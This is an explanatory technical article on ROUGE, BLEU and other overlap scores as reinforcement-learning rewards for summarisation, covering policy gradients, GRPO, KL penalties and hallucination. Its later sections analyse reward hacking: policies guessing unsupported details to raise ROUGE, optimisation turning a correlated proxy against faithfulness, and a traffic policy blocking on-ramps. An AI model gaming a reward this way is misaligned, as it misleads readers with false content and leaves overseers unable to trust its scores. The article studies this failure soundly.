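# ROUGE and other hand-designed rewards in reinforcement learning for text generation: factuality and transfer across domains

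## Text generation as reinforcement learning, and overlap scores as the reward

A text summariser is a program that produces a short version of a document. Researchers usually build one from a large collection of articles, each paired with a human-written summary. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used 287,113 such pairs from the CNN/Daily Mail news collection for training. The simplest way to use the pairs is imitation, which means adjusting the program until it assigns high probability to the human summaries, word by word. In reinforcement learning, the program instead writes its own summaries, a formula gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes summaries like the high-scoring ones more probable.

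The formula still uses the human summary, as a reference to compare with the output. The best-known formula for summaries is ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that an output shares with its reference. BLEU is a similar formula for translation, as is CIDEr for image captions. All three were designed to evaluate finished systems, and researchers started training neural text generators on them around 2015. An output can share nearly all its words with a good reference and still get a name or a date wrong, so a generator that scores higher on ROUGE may not be more accurate. Much of the research on these rewards concerns this difference between overlap and accuracy and how to reduce it with rewards that check facts more directly. Another question is whether gains on one kind of text, such as news, carry over to another, such as radiology reports.

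### Next-token training and its mismatch with use

A generator of this kind writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the source text $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One token goes onto the end of the text and the computation starts again. Standard training minimises the loss

$$L_{ml} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

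where $y^*$ is the human summary and $t$ runs over its tokens. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each human token, given the human tokens before it. Researchers call this maximum-likelihood or cross-entropy training, and also "teacher forcing", because the preceding tokens always come from the human text, whatever the model would have written in their place.

In use, the model has no human text to follow and must continue its own words. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this discrepancy between training and use exposure bias. An odd word early in a summary produces a beginning unlike any in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors accumulate. An earlier remedy was to feed the model some of its own predictions during training while keeping the human word as the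 target, but this can teach the model to repeat words. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next position is still "walk", so training favours a second "walk".

Another mismatch is in what the loss measures. An article has many acceptable summaries, which differ in wording and sentence order, but the next-token loss gives full credit to only one. Paulus and colleagues note that ROUGE allows for some of this flexibility. Researchers in the field also used ROUGE to compare their systems, so training on it directly seemed natural.

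ROUGE is hard to optimize directly because it scores a finished text. A small change in the model's parameters changes the probabilities smoothly, but the generated text either stays the same or changes abruptly, so the score provides no gradient for updating the parameters. The reward is discrete in this sense, though it can still take graded values, such as 0.41 for one summary and 0.42 for the next.

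### ROUGE, BLEU and CIDEr

In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed a family of automatic scores for summaries, mainly because human evaluation cost so much: even a simple manual assessment at the scale of the yearly summarisation contest of the time would have taken over 3,000 hours. The basic unit is the n-gram, a run of $n$ consecutive words. Let $M_n$ be the number of n-grams that the output and the reference share, where a repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in both. Recall, precision and their harmonic mean, F1, are then

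$$R_n = \frac{M_n}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}, \qquad P_n = \frac{M_n}{\text{n-grams in the output}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

ROUGE-1 measures overlap in single words, and ROUGE-2 measures overlap in pairs of adjacent words. Lin defined both using only recall, but later work commonly reports F1. The choice matters more when the score is used as a reward than when it is used only for evaluation, because adding words to a summary can never lower its recall. When there are several references, Lin's procedure scores the output against each one and keeps the highest score.

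ROUGE-L drops the fixed length $n$ and looks for the longest common subsequence: the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, gaps permitted. If that list has $LCS$ words, the reference $m$ words and the output $k$ words, then

$$R_L = \frac{LCS}{m}, \qquad P_L = \frac{LCS}{k}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 P_L R_L}{P_L + R_L}$$

Lin's example uses "police killed the gunman" as the reference. Every sentence in the example has four words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal.

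| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give the two outputs the same score, although one of them reverses who shot whom. ROUGE-L scores them differently because it is sensitive to word order, but the reversed sentence still receives half the maximum score.

BLEU is older and starts from precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe it as a measure of closeness to professional human translation. It combines the precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$, for n-grams of one to four words, in a geometric mean, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty $BP$:

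$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ \exp(1 - r/c) & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference closest to it in length. The precisions are "modified" in that a word is counted at most as many times as it appears in the reference where it appears most often. This rule lowers the word precision of "gunman gunman gunman gunman" against Lin's reference from 1 to 1/4. The brevity penalty discourages outputs that contain only the few words that are sure to match. An output of 8 words against a reference of 10 keeps $e^{-0.25}$, or about 78%, of its score.

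Papineni and colleagues added up the counts over a whole test collection, but a reward must be computed for each output separately. Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, a single zero precision then makes the whole score zero. For example, "police kill the gunman" shares no three-word sequence with its reference, so $p_3$ is zero and so is the score. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained chat models with BLEU as the reward and smoothed the counts to avoid such zeros.

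CIDEr compares the n-grams of an image caption with those of several human captions and gives less weight to n-grams that appear in the captions of many images.

These scores are hand-designed rewards because a person wrote their formulas. A learned reward model, by contrast, is a neural network trained on human preferences or ratings to score outputs. The distinction is not entirely strict, because some hand-designed rewards contain a trained classifier, such as one that estimates whether a summary follows from its article. Overlap scores also take little compute. Chang and colleagues measured BLEU as up to 48 times faster to compute than the scores of a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

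### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning terms, the generator is the policy, a probability distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over outputs $y$ given a source $x$, with parameters $\theta$. Each token it chooses is an action. The policy receives a single reward $r(y)$ when the text is complete. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward over the texts the policy produces.

To do so without a gradient of $r$, one can differentiate the probabilities instead. The expected reward is $\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, r(y)$ (leaving out $x$ for brevity). Only $p_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, so

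$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient, and the algorithm that estimates it from sampled outputs is REINFORCE. Subtracting the baseline $b$ makes the estimate much less noisy. It leaves the average unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled text, because the probabilities sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. Apart from the factor in front, each update is ordinary next-token training with the model's own output in place of the human one. Samples that score above the baseline become more probable, and those below it less probable. In the simplest versions, every token of a sample receives the same weight, so a wrong date in a summary that otherwise matches its reference well becomes more probable along with the rest.

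Ranzato and colleagues made this work for recurrent neural networks, then the standard text generators. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, the search space is so large that a policy starting from random choices almost never produces anything worth rewarding, and they could not get plain REINFORCE to converge. Their method, MIXER, starts from a model that is already competent from next-token training. It then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sequence, later to the last four or six, and so on until it covers the whole sequence.

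They tested it on news headlines with ROUGE-2 as the reward, and on German-English translation and image captions with BLEU. Compared with next-token training, scores rose from 13.01 to 16.22 for headlines, from 17.74 to 20.73 for translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 for captions. They also measured the headline models with BLEU. Next-token training gave a BLEU of 8.16 and training on BLEU raised this to 9.32, but training on ROUGE lowered it to 5.80. Ranzato and colleagues took this as evidence for optimising whichever metric the test will use. It is also an early sign that a higher overlap score need not mean a better headline, since a clearly better headline would be unlikely to lose almost a third of its BLEU.

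MIXER needed a small extra predictor to estimate the baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, found a way to do without it. For each image the model produces two captions: a random sample $y^s$, and the greedy output $\hat{y}$, which takes the most probable word at every step, as the system would in use. The reward of the greedy caption is the baseline, and the update follows

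$$(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y}))\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^s)$$

If the sample scores 0.45 and the greedy caption 0.40, training raises the sample's probability in proportion to the difference of 0.05. With CIDEr as the reward, Rennie and colleagues raised the best CIDEr result on the public captioning test from 104.9 to 114.7. In their comparison with next-token training, BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR (another overlap score) also rose, so the conflict between scores in the headline experiment does not always occur, though short captions with five human references per image may be an easier case.

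### Group-relative training and the KL penalty

Self-critical training became a standard method, and later work varied its baseline. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced the greedy-output baseline and reported better results without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) describes a captioning system, also trained with a CIDEr reward, that uses the mean reward of several sampled captions as its baseline.

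Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, rests on the same idea. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and output $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the output gets this same value, which takes the place of $r(y) - b$ in the policy gradient. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability in one round of updates. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 outputs per question, while Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used four in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*.

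Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it magnifies small differences in overlap rewards, whether or not they mean anything. Suppose four summaries of one article have ROUGE scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Four summaries with scores of 0.29, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 have the same advantages, although the differences in score may result only from a synonym or a word such as "the". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias for questions with right and wrong answers, where prompts on which the outputs vary little get extra weight. Leaving out the division removes the bias, but it also gives less weight to a prompt with one rare success among many failures, and that success may be what the model should learn from. According to *OR Else* (2026), a variant called Dr. GRPO corrects a separate bias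 in the original objective that can favour longer and longer responses.

Most of these training runs include some limit on how far the policy can change in pursuit of a high score. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) penalizes the policy for moving away from the model with which training began. It compares the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model assign to the same tokens, on texts that the current policy has written. The penalty is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour tokens to which the starting model gives low probability. A coefficient, 0.04 in the DeepSeekMath run, sets its weight against the reward. GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss, whereas other methods subtract it from the reward. (The literature often calls the starting model the "reference model", which is unrelated to a reference text.) The penalty measures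 only distance from the starting model, so it penalizes a change towards accuracy as much as an equally large change towards error.

### From 2015 to the return of overlap rewards

Ranzato and colleagues started this line of work in 2015, and self-critical training made it practical a year later. In 2017 Paulus and colleagues applied it to summarising full news articles, with ROUGE as the reward. They mixed in the next-token loss because they expected that a model could game the score. Around 2020 attention shifted to learned reward models, which can score an open-ended answer without a reference. Overlap rewards had a poor reputation by then, and Chang and colleagues list unstable training and degraded text among the problems of the earlier work. Overlap rewards returned in 2025 because GRPO had succeeded with simple rules, such as checking the final answer to a mathematics problem, and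 because a strong language model could now write a decent reference for almost any prompt. Chang and colleagues used BLEU as a GRPO reward for general instruction following, and Li and colleagues tried ROUGE-L alongside learned scorers for long answers.

### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

Generated text is faithful (some papers say factually consistent) if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. Suppose an article reads, "Harwick council voted seven to four on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane library in March." The summary "Harwick library to close in March" is faithful. If the reporter got the month wrong and the library will close in May, the summary is still faithful, but it is not factual.

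A hallucination is content that the source does not support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) classifies hallucinations by where their material comes from, and does not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the document. "Council votes seven to four to keep library open" is an intrinsic hallucination because it misrepresents material from the article. "Council to close library that opened in 1962" contains an extrinsic hallucination because the article gives no opening date. The date may well be correct, and if so the summary is factual but unfaithful. Opinions differ on how bad that is. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) allows that correct additions could improve summaries. That seems right for readers who want background, but not for those who need to know what the document says.

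Real systems often hallucinate. One of Ranzato and colleagues' sample articles reports a warning that Greece risks bankruptcy *if* it does not take radical measures, but the headline generated by MIXER states that Greece "does not take radical measures". *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) cites an analysis in which Falke and colleagues found hallucinated content in 25% of the summaries from three systems that were then among the best.

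ROUGE, BLEU and CIDEr compare the output with the reference, not the source text, so they can reflect faithfulness to the source only indirectly. The reference may itself contain unsupported details. In an example from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, the human-written summary gives the year as 2016, which appears nowhere in the article. A model that reproduced the year would have matched one more word of the reference.

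## What ROUGE rewards and what it ignores

Because ROUGE rewards only wording shared with the reference, it can put a false sentence ahead of a true one. Suppose an article and its reference summary both read "the court rejected the appeal on monday", and a policy writes two summaries:

- "the court granted the appeal on monday" (false)
- "judges dismissed the challenge on monday" (faithful)

With $m$ matching words, $c$ words in the output and $r$ in the reference, ROUGE-1 F1 simplifies to

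$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

The false summary has seven words, like the reference, and six of them match: "the" twice, "court", "appeal", "on" and "monday". Its ROUGE-1 is 12/14, or 0.86. Each text contains six pairs of adjacent words. Changing "rejected" to "granted" changes the two pairs that include the verb and leaves four matching, so ROUGE-2 is 8/12, or 0.67. The faithful summary has six words, and only "the", "on" and "monday" match, so its ROUGE-1 is 6/13, or 0.46. Its only matching pair is "on monday", so its ROUGE-2 is 2/11, or 0.18. ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1 for both summaries because the matching words appear in the same order as in the reference. If these two summaries were the whole group in a GRPO update, the false one would get an advantage of 1 and the faithful one −1.

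Real systems produce similar cases. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* includes five machine-written summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London.

| Error in the summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" has already become mayor | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
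| Goldsmith is a "former London mayoral candidate" | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| The nominee is Sadiq Khan, his likely Labour rival, described as a former mayor | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| "Zac Goldwin" wants to be Labour's candidate | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| None | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The accurate summary has the highest score on all three measures, so ROUGE does carry some information about accuracy here. But the others also score well for this task. The "Nigel Goldsmith" summary has the wrong first name, the wrong party and the wrong outcome, yet its ROUGE-1 score is higher than its system's average over 500 articles (0.30) and the average of the best of the five systems (0.38). Its ROUGE-2 score of 0.06 is below its system's average of 0.09. The summary with the invented name "Zac Goldwin" scored 0.26 on ROUGE-2, more than five times the average of the system that produced it.

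### When a guess pays

A summariser is often uncertain about a detail and must either guess it or leave it out. The F1 formula determines which choice has the higher expected score. The threshold below is derived from that formula and is not a result from the literature.

Take a summary with score $F = 2m/(c+r)$ and add one word, which matches the reference with probability $q$. The output is now one word longer and has $q$ more matches on average, so adding the word raises the expected score exactly when

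$$\frac{2(m+q)}{c+r+1} > \frac{2m}{c+r} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F}{2}$$

Adding a guessed word to a summary raises its expected ROUGE-1 F1 score if the word's chance of matching is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 0.40 the threshold is 0.20, so even a guess that misses almost four times in five can raise the expected score. An F1 of 0.40 is ordinary for a news summariser. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) lists 13 systems tested on the CNN/Daily Mail articles, all with a ROUGE-1 between 0.39 and 0.42.

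The derivation assumes a single fixed reference, one added word, no change to the rest of the summary and no other penalty, such as one on KL divergence. For ROUGE recall, the threshold is zero. The same rule holds for ROUGE-2 when the word is added at the end, with $F$ replaced by the ROUGE-2 score and $q$ by the chance that the new word pair matches.

The threshold is low because a correct guess raises the score much more than a wrong one lowers it. The five ROUGE-1 scores in the table are all consistent with a 16-word reference. On that count, the "Zac Goldwin" summary has 7 matches in 17 words and scores 14/33, or 0.424. One of the matches is "2016", the unsupported year in the reference. Without it, the summary would have 6 matches in 16 words and score 0.375, so including the year raised the score by 0.049. If the 16-word reference had not contained the year, including it would have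 lowered the score by only 0.011, from 0.375 to 0.364. Guessing the year therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of a match is above about 19%.

An invented detail raises the expected score only if it is likely enough to match the reference. A first name picked from hundreds has little chance of matching. A weekday picked at random from five has a one-in-five chance, which breaks even when F1 is 0.40, so any hint about the right day raises the expected score. Guessing therefore works best for details with few likely values, such as days, years, parties and job titles, which readers easily believe. The threshold falls with F1. At an F1 of 0.20, a one-in-ten chance breaks even, so guessing most readily raises the score on articles that the system already summarises badly.

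Under ROUGE, replacing a word is even easier to justify than adding one, because the length stays the same. If a vague word such as "recently" has no chance of matching the reference, any specific date that might match is a better choice.

Here $q$ is the probability that the human writer used the word, not that the word is true. A correct detail that the writer left out therefore lowers the reward as much as an invented one.

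### Equal weights, no source, flawed references

Three separate faults produce these results, and a change that repairs one can leave the others in place.

ROUGE-1 gives every word the same weight. Writing "a court" for "the court" lowers the score of the court summary exactly as much as writing "granted" for "rejected". ROUGE-2 penalizes the wrong verb more, but only because the verb belongs to two word pairs, while "the", as the first word of the sentence, belongs to one. Generated summaries do sometimes get one important word wrong. In an example from Kryściński and colleagues, a teacher named Brady Olson tackled a teenage gunman at his school, but in the generated summary Olson himself opens fire.

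In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) sorted the word matches counted by ROUGE-1 by type, for summaries from TAC 2008 (a yearly evaluation contest) and from two CNN/Daily Mail systems. Stopwords (common words such as "the" and "on") made up 54.6% of the matches in the contest summaries and 48.4% in the others. The court example is typical, with three stopwords among its six matches. Matches that belonged to a complete subject, verb and object shared by the summary and its reference made up only 0.3% in the contest summaries and 1.5% in the others.

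Those last two figures are low partly because all three words had to match exactly, so a paraphrase did not count. A second analysis avoids this problem by using passages in the TAC summaries and references that experts had marked as expressing the same information, whatever the wording. On average, only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score came from matches between such passages, even though Deutsch and Roth resolved every ambiguous match in ROUGE's favour. Most of the rest reflected a shared topic or grammar. A summary can therefore earn a good part of its score by being about the right topic.

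ROUGE also doesn't check a summary against the source article, so it penalises correct statements as well as letting false ones through. Suppose the article about the court also gave the vote, and a summary read "the court rejected the appeal on monday by four votes to one". All seven words of the reference match, but the summary has twelve words and scores 14/19, or 0.74. The false summary, in which the court grants the appeal, still gets 0.86. A score with access to the article could tell a supported addition from an invented one. PARENT, a later score for text generated from tables, checks wording against the table.

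A reward that checks a summary only against its source would also be flawed. As *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* points out, the first sentence of a document always follows from the document, so a policy could get full marks for faithfulness by copying it. The reference summary is still useful as a guide to which content matters.

References contain errors, though, and ROUGE rewards a policy for reproducing them. The BBC summaries in that collection are opening sentences by the journalists who wrote the articles, and most of them contain something that the rest of the article does not support. "2016" happened to be true, but a policy cannot learn from the reward when such additions are safe, because the reward depends only on whether the same addition is in the reference. Kryściński and colleagues also found links to other stories, placeholder text and stray web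 code in references collected automatically from news sites. One reference from the Newsroom collection is an invitation to visit the *Washington Post*'s website, and a policy could earn the maximum reward on that article only by reproducing the advertisement. Such noise affected about 3% of Newsroom and 0.47% of the CNN/Daily Mail training set, so it matters much less for training than the plausible additions do.

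### Stemming, extra references and softer matching

Researchers have proposed many adjustments to ROUGE, and the court example is short enough to test several by hand. Stemming reduces words to their roots, so "killed" matches "kill". The second human summary, used in the rows with an extra reference, is "judges threw out the appeal on monday".

| Version of ROUGE-1 | "the court granted…" (false) | "judges dismissed…" (faithful) |
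|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| With stemming | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Without stopwords | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| With "dismissed" and "challenge" accepted as synonyms | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Two references, higher score counts | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Two references, average score | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The false summary scores higher than the faithful one in every row. Stemming changes nothing here and can do harm elsewhere. In Lin's police example, it raises the ROUGE-1 of the reversed sentence, "the gunman kill police", from 0.75 to a perfect 1. Removing stopwords takes undeserved credit away from both summaries, but it widens the gap because most of the words the faithful summary shares with the reference are stopwords.

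Synonym matching helps the faithful summary most. Kryściński and colleagues describe several versions of ROUGE that use synonym dictionaries or word similarity, none of which became popular. These versions correct an unfair penalty for paraphrase, but they don't lower the false summary's score, which is high because six of its seven words are right.

BERTScore goes further and drops exact matching. It uses a neural network to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context, then pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text. "Dismissed" would then get credit for matching "rejected", but "granted" probably would too, because it occurs in much the same sentences. Deutsch and Roth found that only 15% of BERTScore came from passages with the same information, less than for ROUGE. They also tested ten other automatic scores, and all ten agreed more closely with ROUGE than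 with expert counts of shared information. A newer score may well have the same weakness.

A second reference helps when its wording is close to the faithful summary's. It can also reduce the reward for unsupported details, depending on how the scores are combined. If one of four human writers adds the year, averaging the four scores reduces the expected gain from guessing it, because the guess doesn't match the other three references. Under Lin's procedure, which keeps the highest score, the reference with the year can still determine the result. Extra references also reduce the influence of one person's choice of content, which can be large. Kryściński and colleagues had people mark the important sentences in 100 news articles averaging about 17 sentences, and on average fewer than one sentence per article got three or more of the five possible votes. But the large news collections used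 for training usually have just one reference per article.

Synonyms, stems and vectors all change how ROUGE compares the output with the reference, but none of them compares the output with the source. If the reference contains a year that the source doesn't support, an output that repeats the year gets just as much credit under any of these adjustments.

### ROUGE as a target

When a system is trained on ROUGE, it matters how high the score can go and what a very high score would mean. Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, studied this for extractive summaries, which consist of sentences copied from the document. She assumed that ROUGE measures quality, so her objections do not depend on the faults above.

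She first proved that finding the extract with the highest ROUGE is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The proof starts from a known hard problem: choose a fixed number of points in a network so that, together with their neighbours, they cover as much of the network as possible. Each point becomes a sentence that lists the point and its neighbours, and the reference lists every point, so the best summary would solve the network problem. In practice this hardly matters. A greedy method that keeps adding the best remaining sentence reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.505 on a news collection from 2004, and an exact search reached 0.499. (The greedy method could cut its last sentence to fit the length limit, which probably explains why it came out ahead.)

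The lack of a meaningful maximum is more serious for a reward. Schluter averaged scores over several references, which was standard practice by then, instead of taking the highest score as Lin had. A perfect average requires all the references to contain the same words in the same numbers, and human summaries never do. She scored one human summary in the news collection against the other three and got 0.40 for ROUGE-1 and 0.09 for ROUGE-2. The best greedy extracts reached 0.51 and 0.20. The program that built these extracts could see the references, so the case is artificial, but it shows that sentences selected purely for overlap can far outscore a good human summary. A policy that exceeds 0.40 ROUGE-1 on such a collection is therefore not necessarily better than the human writers, and any further gain may have little to do with quality.

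When there is only one reference, as is usual in training, only a summary with exactly the reference's words can get a perfect score. Otherwise, the attainable score depends on the kind of text. The best greedy extracts had a ROUGE-1 of 0.51 for the news collection, 0.64 for Wikipedia articles and 0.84 for judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, where the summaries were also much longer. Raw ROUGE gains from different domains are therefore hard to compare, since a score of 0.50 is close to the limit for news but poor for court judgments.

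### What ROUGE was built to do

The main defence of ROUGE is that its designers never meant it to check facts. In *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2003), Lin and Hovy sought an automatic substitute for the human judges at the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly contest between summarisation systems. For each unit of a human summary, the judges marked whether the system's summary expressed all, most, some, hardly any or none of it, and the average of these marks was the system's coverage score. Lin and Hovy assumed that a summary is better the closer it is to a professional's, and tested whether counts of shared words would rank the systems in the same order as the judges did. When they counted single words and left out stopwords, the two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.99 depending on the task.

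This is good evidence for the intended purpose, which was to compare systems by their average score over many documents. An undeserved match in one summary has little effect on such an average, and if all systems benefit about equally from these matches, their ranking doesn't change. A reward, however, has to be right about individual summaries, and often about which of two summaries of the same article is better.

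The defence also depends on what the judges measured. Their coverage score counted how much of the human summary a system had reproduced, so adding a false statement to an otherwise complete summary did not lower it. They rated grammar, cohesion and coherence separately, but did not rate whether the summary was true to the documents. ROUGE's high correlation is therefore with a human score that also ignored invented content. That omission may have been reasonable for systems that copied whole sentences, since copying rarely turns "rejected" into "granted", but a neural generator that writes word by word can easily make that mistake.

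## Why a correlated reward can fail once it is optimised

A correlation between a reward and faithfulness describes a particular set of outputs, and training changes the outputs. Suppose a study found that ROUGE tracks faithfulness fairly well across summaries. Training on ROUGE might still not make summaries more faithful, because it makes high-scoring outputs common, including some that were too rare in the original set to affect the correlation much.

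*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a policy controls a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. When the cars drive much as people do, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy trained on average speed alone learned to block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, which raised the average, while the cars on the ramps stood still.

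### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far training can go in this direction, and its effect has an exact formula. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi$ the policy under training and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. For a given source text, training seeks the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another must leave the total unchanged. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$, which is $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)) - \beta$, therefore has the same value for every output. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

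$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is the old one times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, rescaled. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which derives the same formula, calls this exponential tilting. An output whose reward is 0.4 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of $e^{0.4/\beta}$, which is about 2 at a $\beta$ of 0.5 and about 55 at 0.1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the starting model can produce at all.

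Here is a constructed example, with numbers that keep the arithmetic short. For one article, the starting model writes one of three summaries:

- A is faithful, with reward 0.5 and probability 0.5.
- B is off-topic and unfaithful, with reward 0.1 and probability 0.4.
- C nearly copies the reference but has a wrong name, with reward 0.9 and probability 0.1.

If we score faithfulness as 1 for A and 0 for the others, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The mean reward is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.38$, with a standard deviation of 0.256. Only A contributes to the mean of the product of reward and faithfulness, which is 0.25. The covariance is therefore $0.25 - 0.38 \times 0.5 = 0.06$, and the correlation is $0.06 / (0.256 \times 0.5)$, or about 0.47.

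When $\beta$ is 0.5, the formula gives A a weight of $0.5e^{1} = 1.359$, B $0.4e^{0.2} = 0.489$ and C $0.1e^{1.8} = 0.605$. The weights add up to 2.453, so A's new probability is 1.359/2.453, or 55%. The same calculation with smaller values of $\beta$ gives the other rows.

| $\beta$ | A (faithful) | B | C (wrong name) | Mean reward | Correlation of reward and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
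| Starting model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 46% | 8% | 46% | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.1% | 91% | 0.87 | −0.97 |

At first, A and C both grow by replacing B, and faithfulness improves. Once B is rare, C can grow only by replacing A. The mean reward rises throughout, so someone watching only the reward would see nothing wrong.

Differentiating the formula gives the general rule. Let $F$ be faithfulness and let $\lambda = 1/\beta$ stand for the strength of the optimisation. Then

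$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[F] = \text{Cov}_{\pi}(r, F)$$

The covariance is taken over the outputs of the current policy, which at $\lambda = 0$ is the starting model. A positive correlation on the starting model's outputs therefore guarantees that the first small amount of optimisation helps, but not that further optimisation does. In the example, the covariance reaches zero at a $\beta$ of about 0.58, where 56% of outputs are faithful. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.29, the policy is less faithful than the starting model.

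A higher correlation may not help much. If C had a starting probability of 0.001, with 0.499 for B, the correlation would be 0.99, and a study of 300 summaries would probably contain no C. After optimisation at a $\beta$ of 0.05, the faithful share would still be only 14%.

### Rewards that no policy can exploit

One response is to look for a reward that cannot fail in this way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a reward exists. They call the reward used in training the proxy, and the reward that measures what the designer wants the true reward. The two are hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

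Their main theorem concerns problems with finitely many states and actions. When every stochastic policy is allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The condition is strict because expected reward averages over outputs, so the sizes of the differences matter as well as the order. For example, a bad, a middling and a good summary might have true qualities of 0, 0.4 and 1 and proxy scores of 0, 0.6 and 1, so that the proxy ranks all three correctly. A policy that always writes the middling summary averages 0.6 in score and 0.4 in quality, while a policy that writes the good and the bad summary equally often averages 0.5 on both. Moving from the second policy to the first raises the score and lowers the quality.

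Restricting attention to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't change the result, but restricting it to a finite list of policies does. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list whose policies don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. If it must either clean each room or leave it, rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe. Rewarding it for only one is not, because the robot would then rank cleaning that room above cleaning the other two. Roughly, details can be safely left out of a reward when together they matter less than any single detail that remains.

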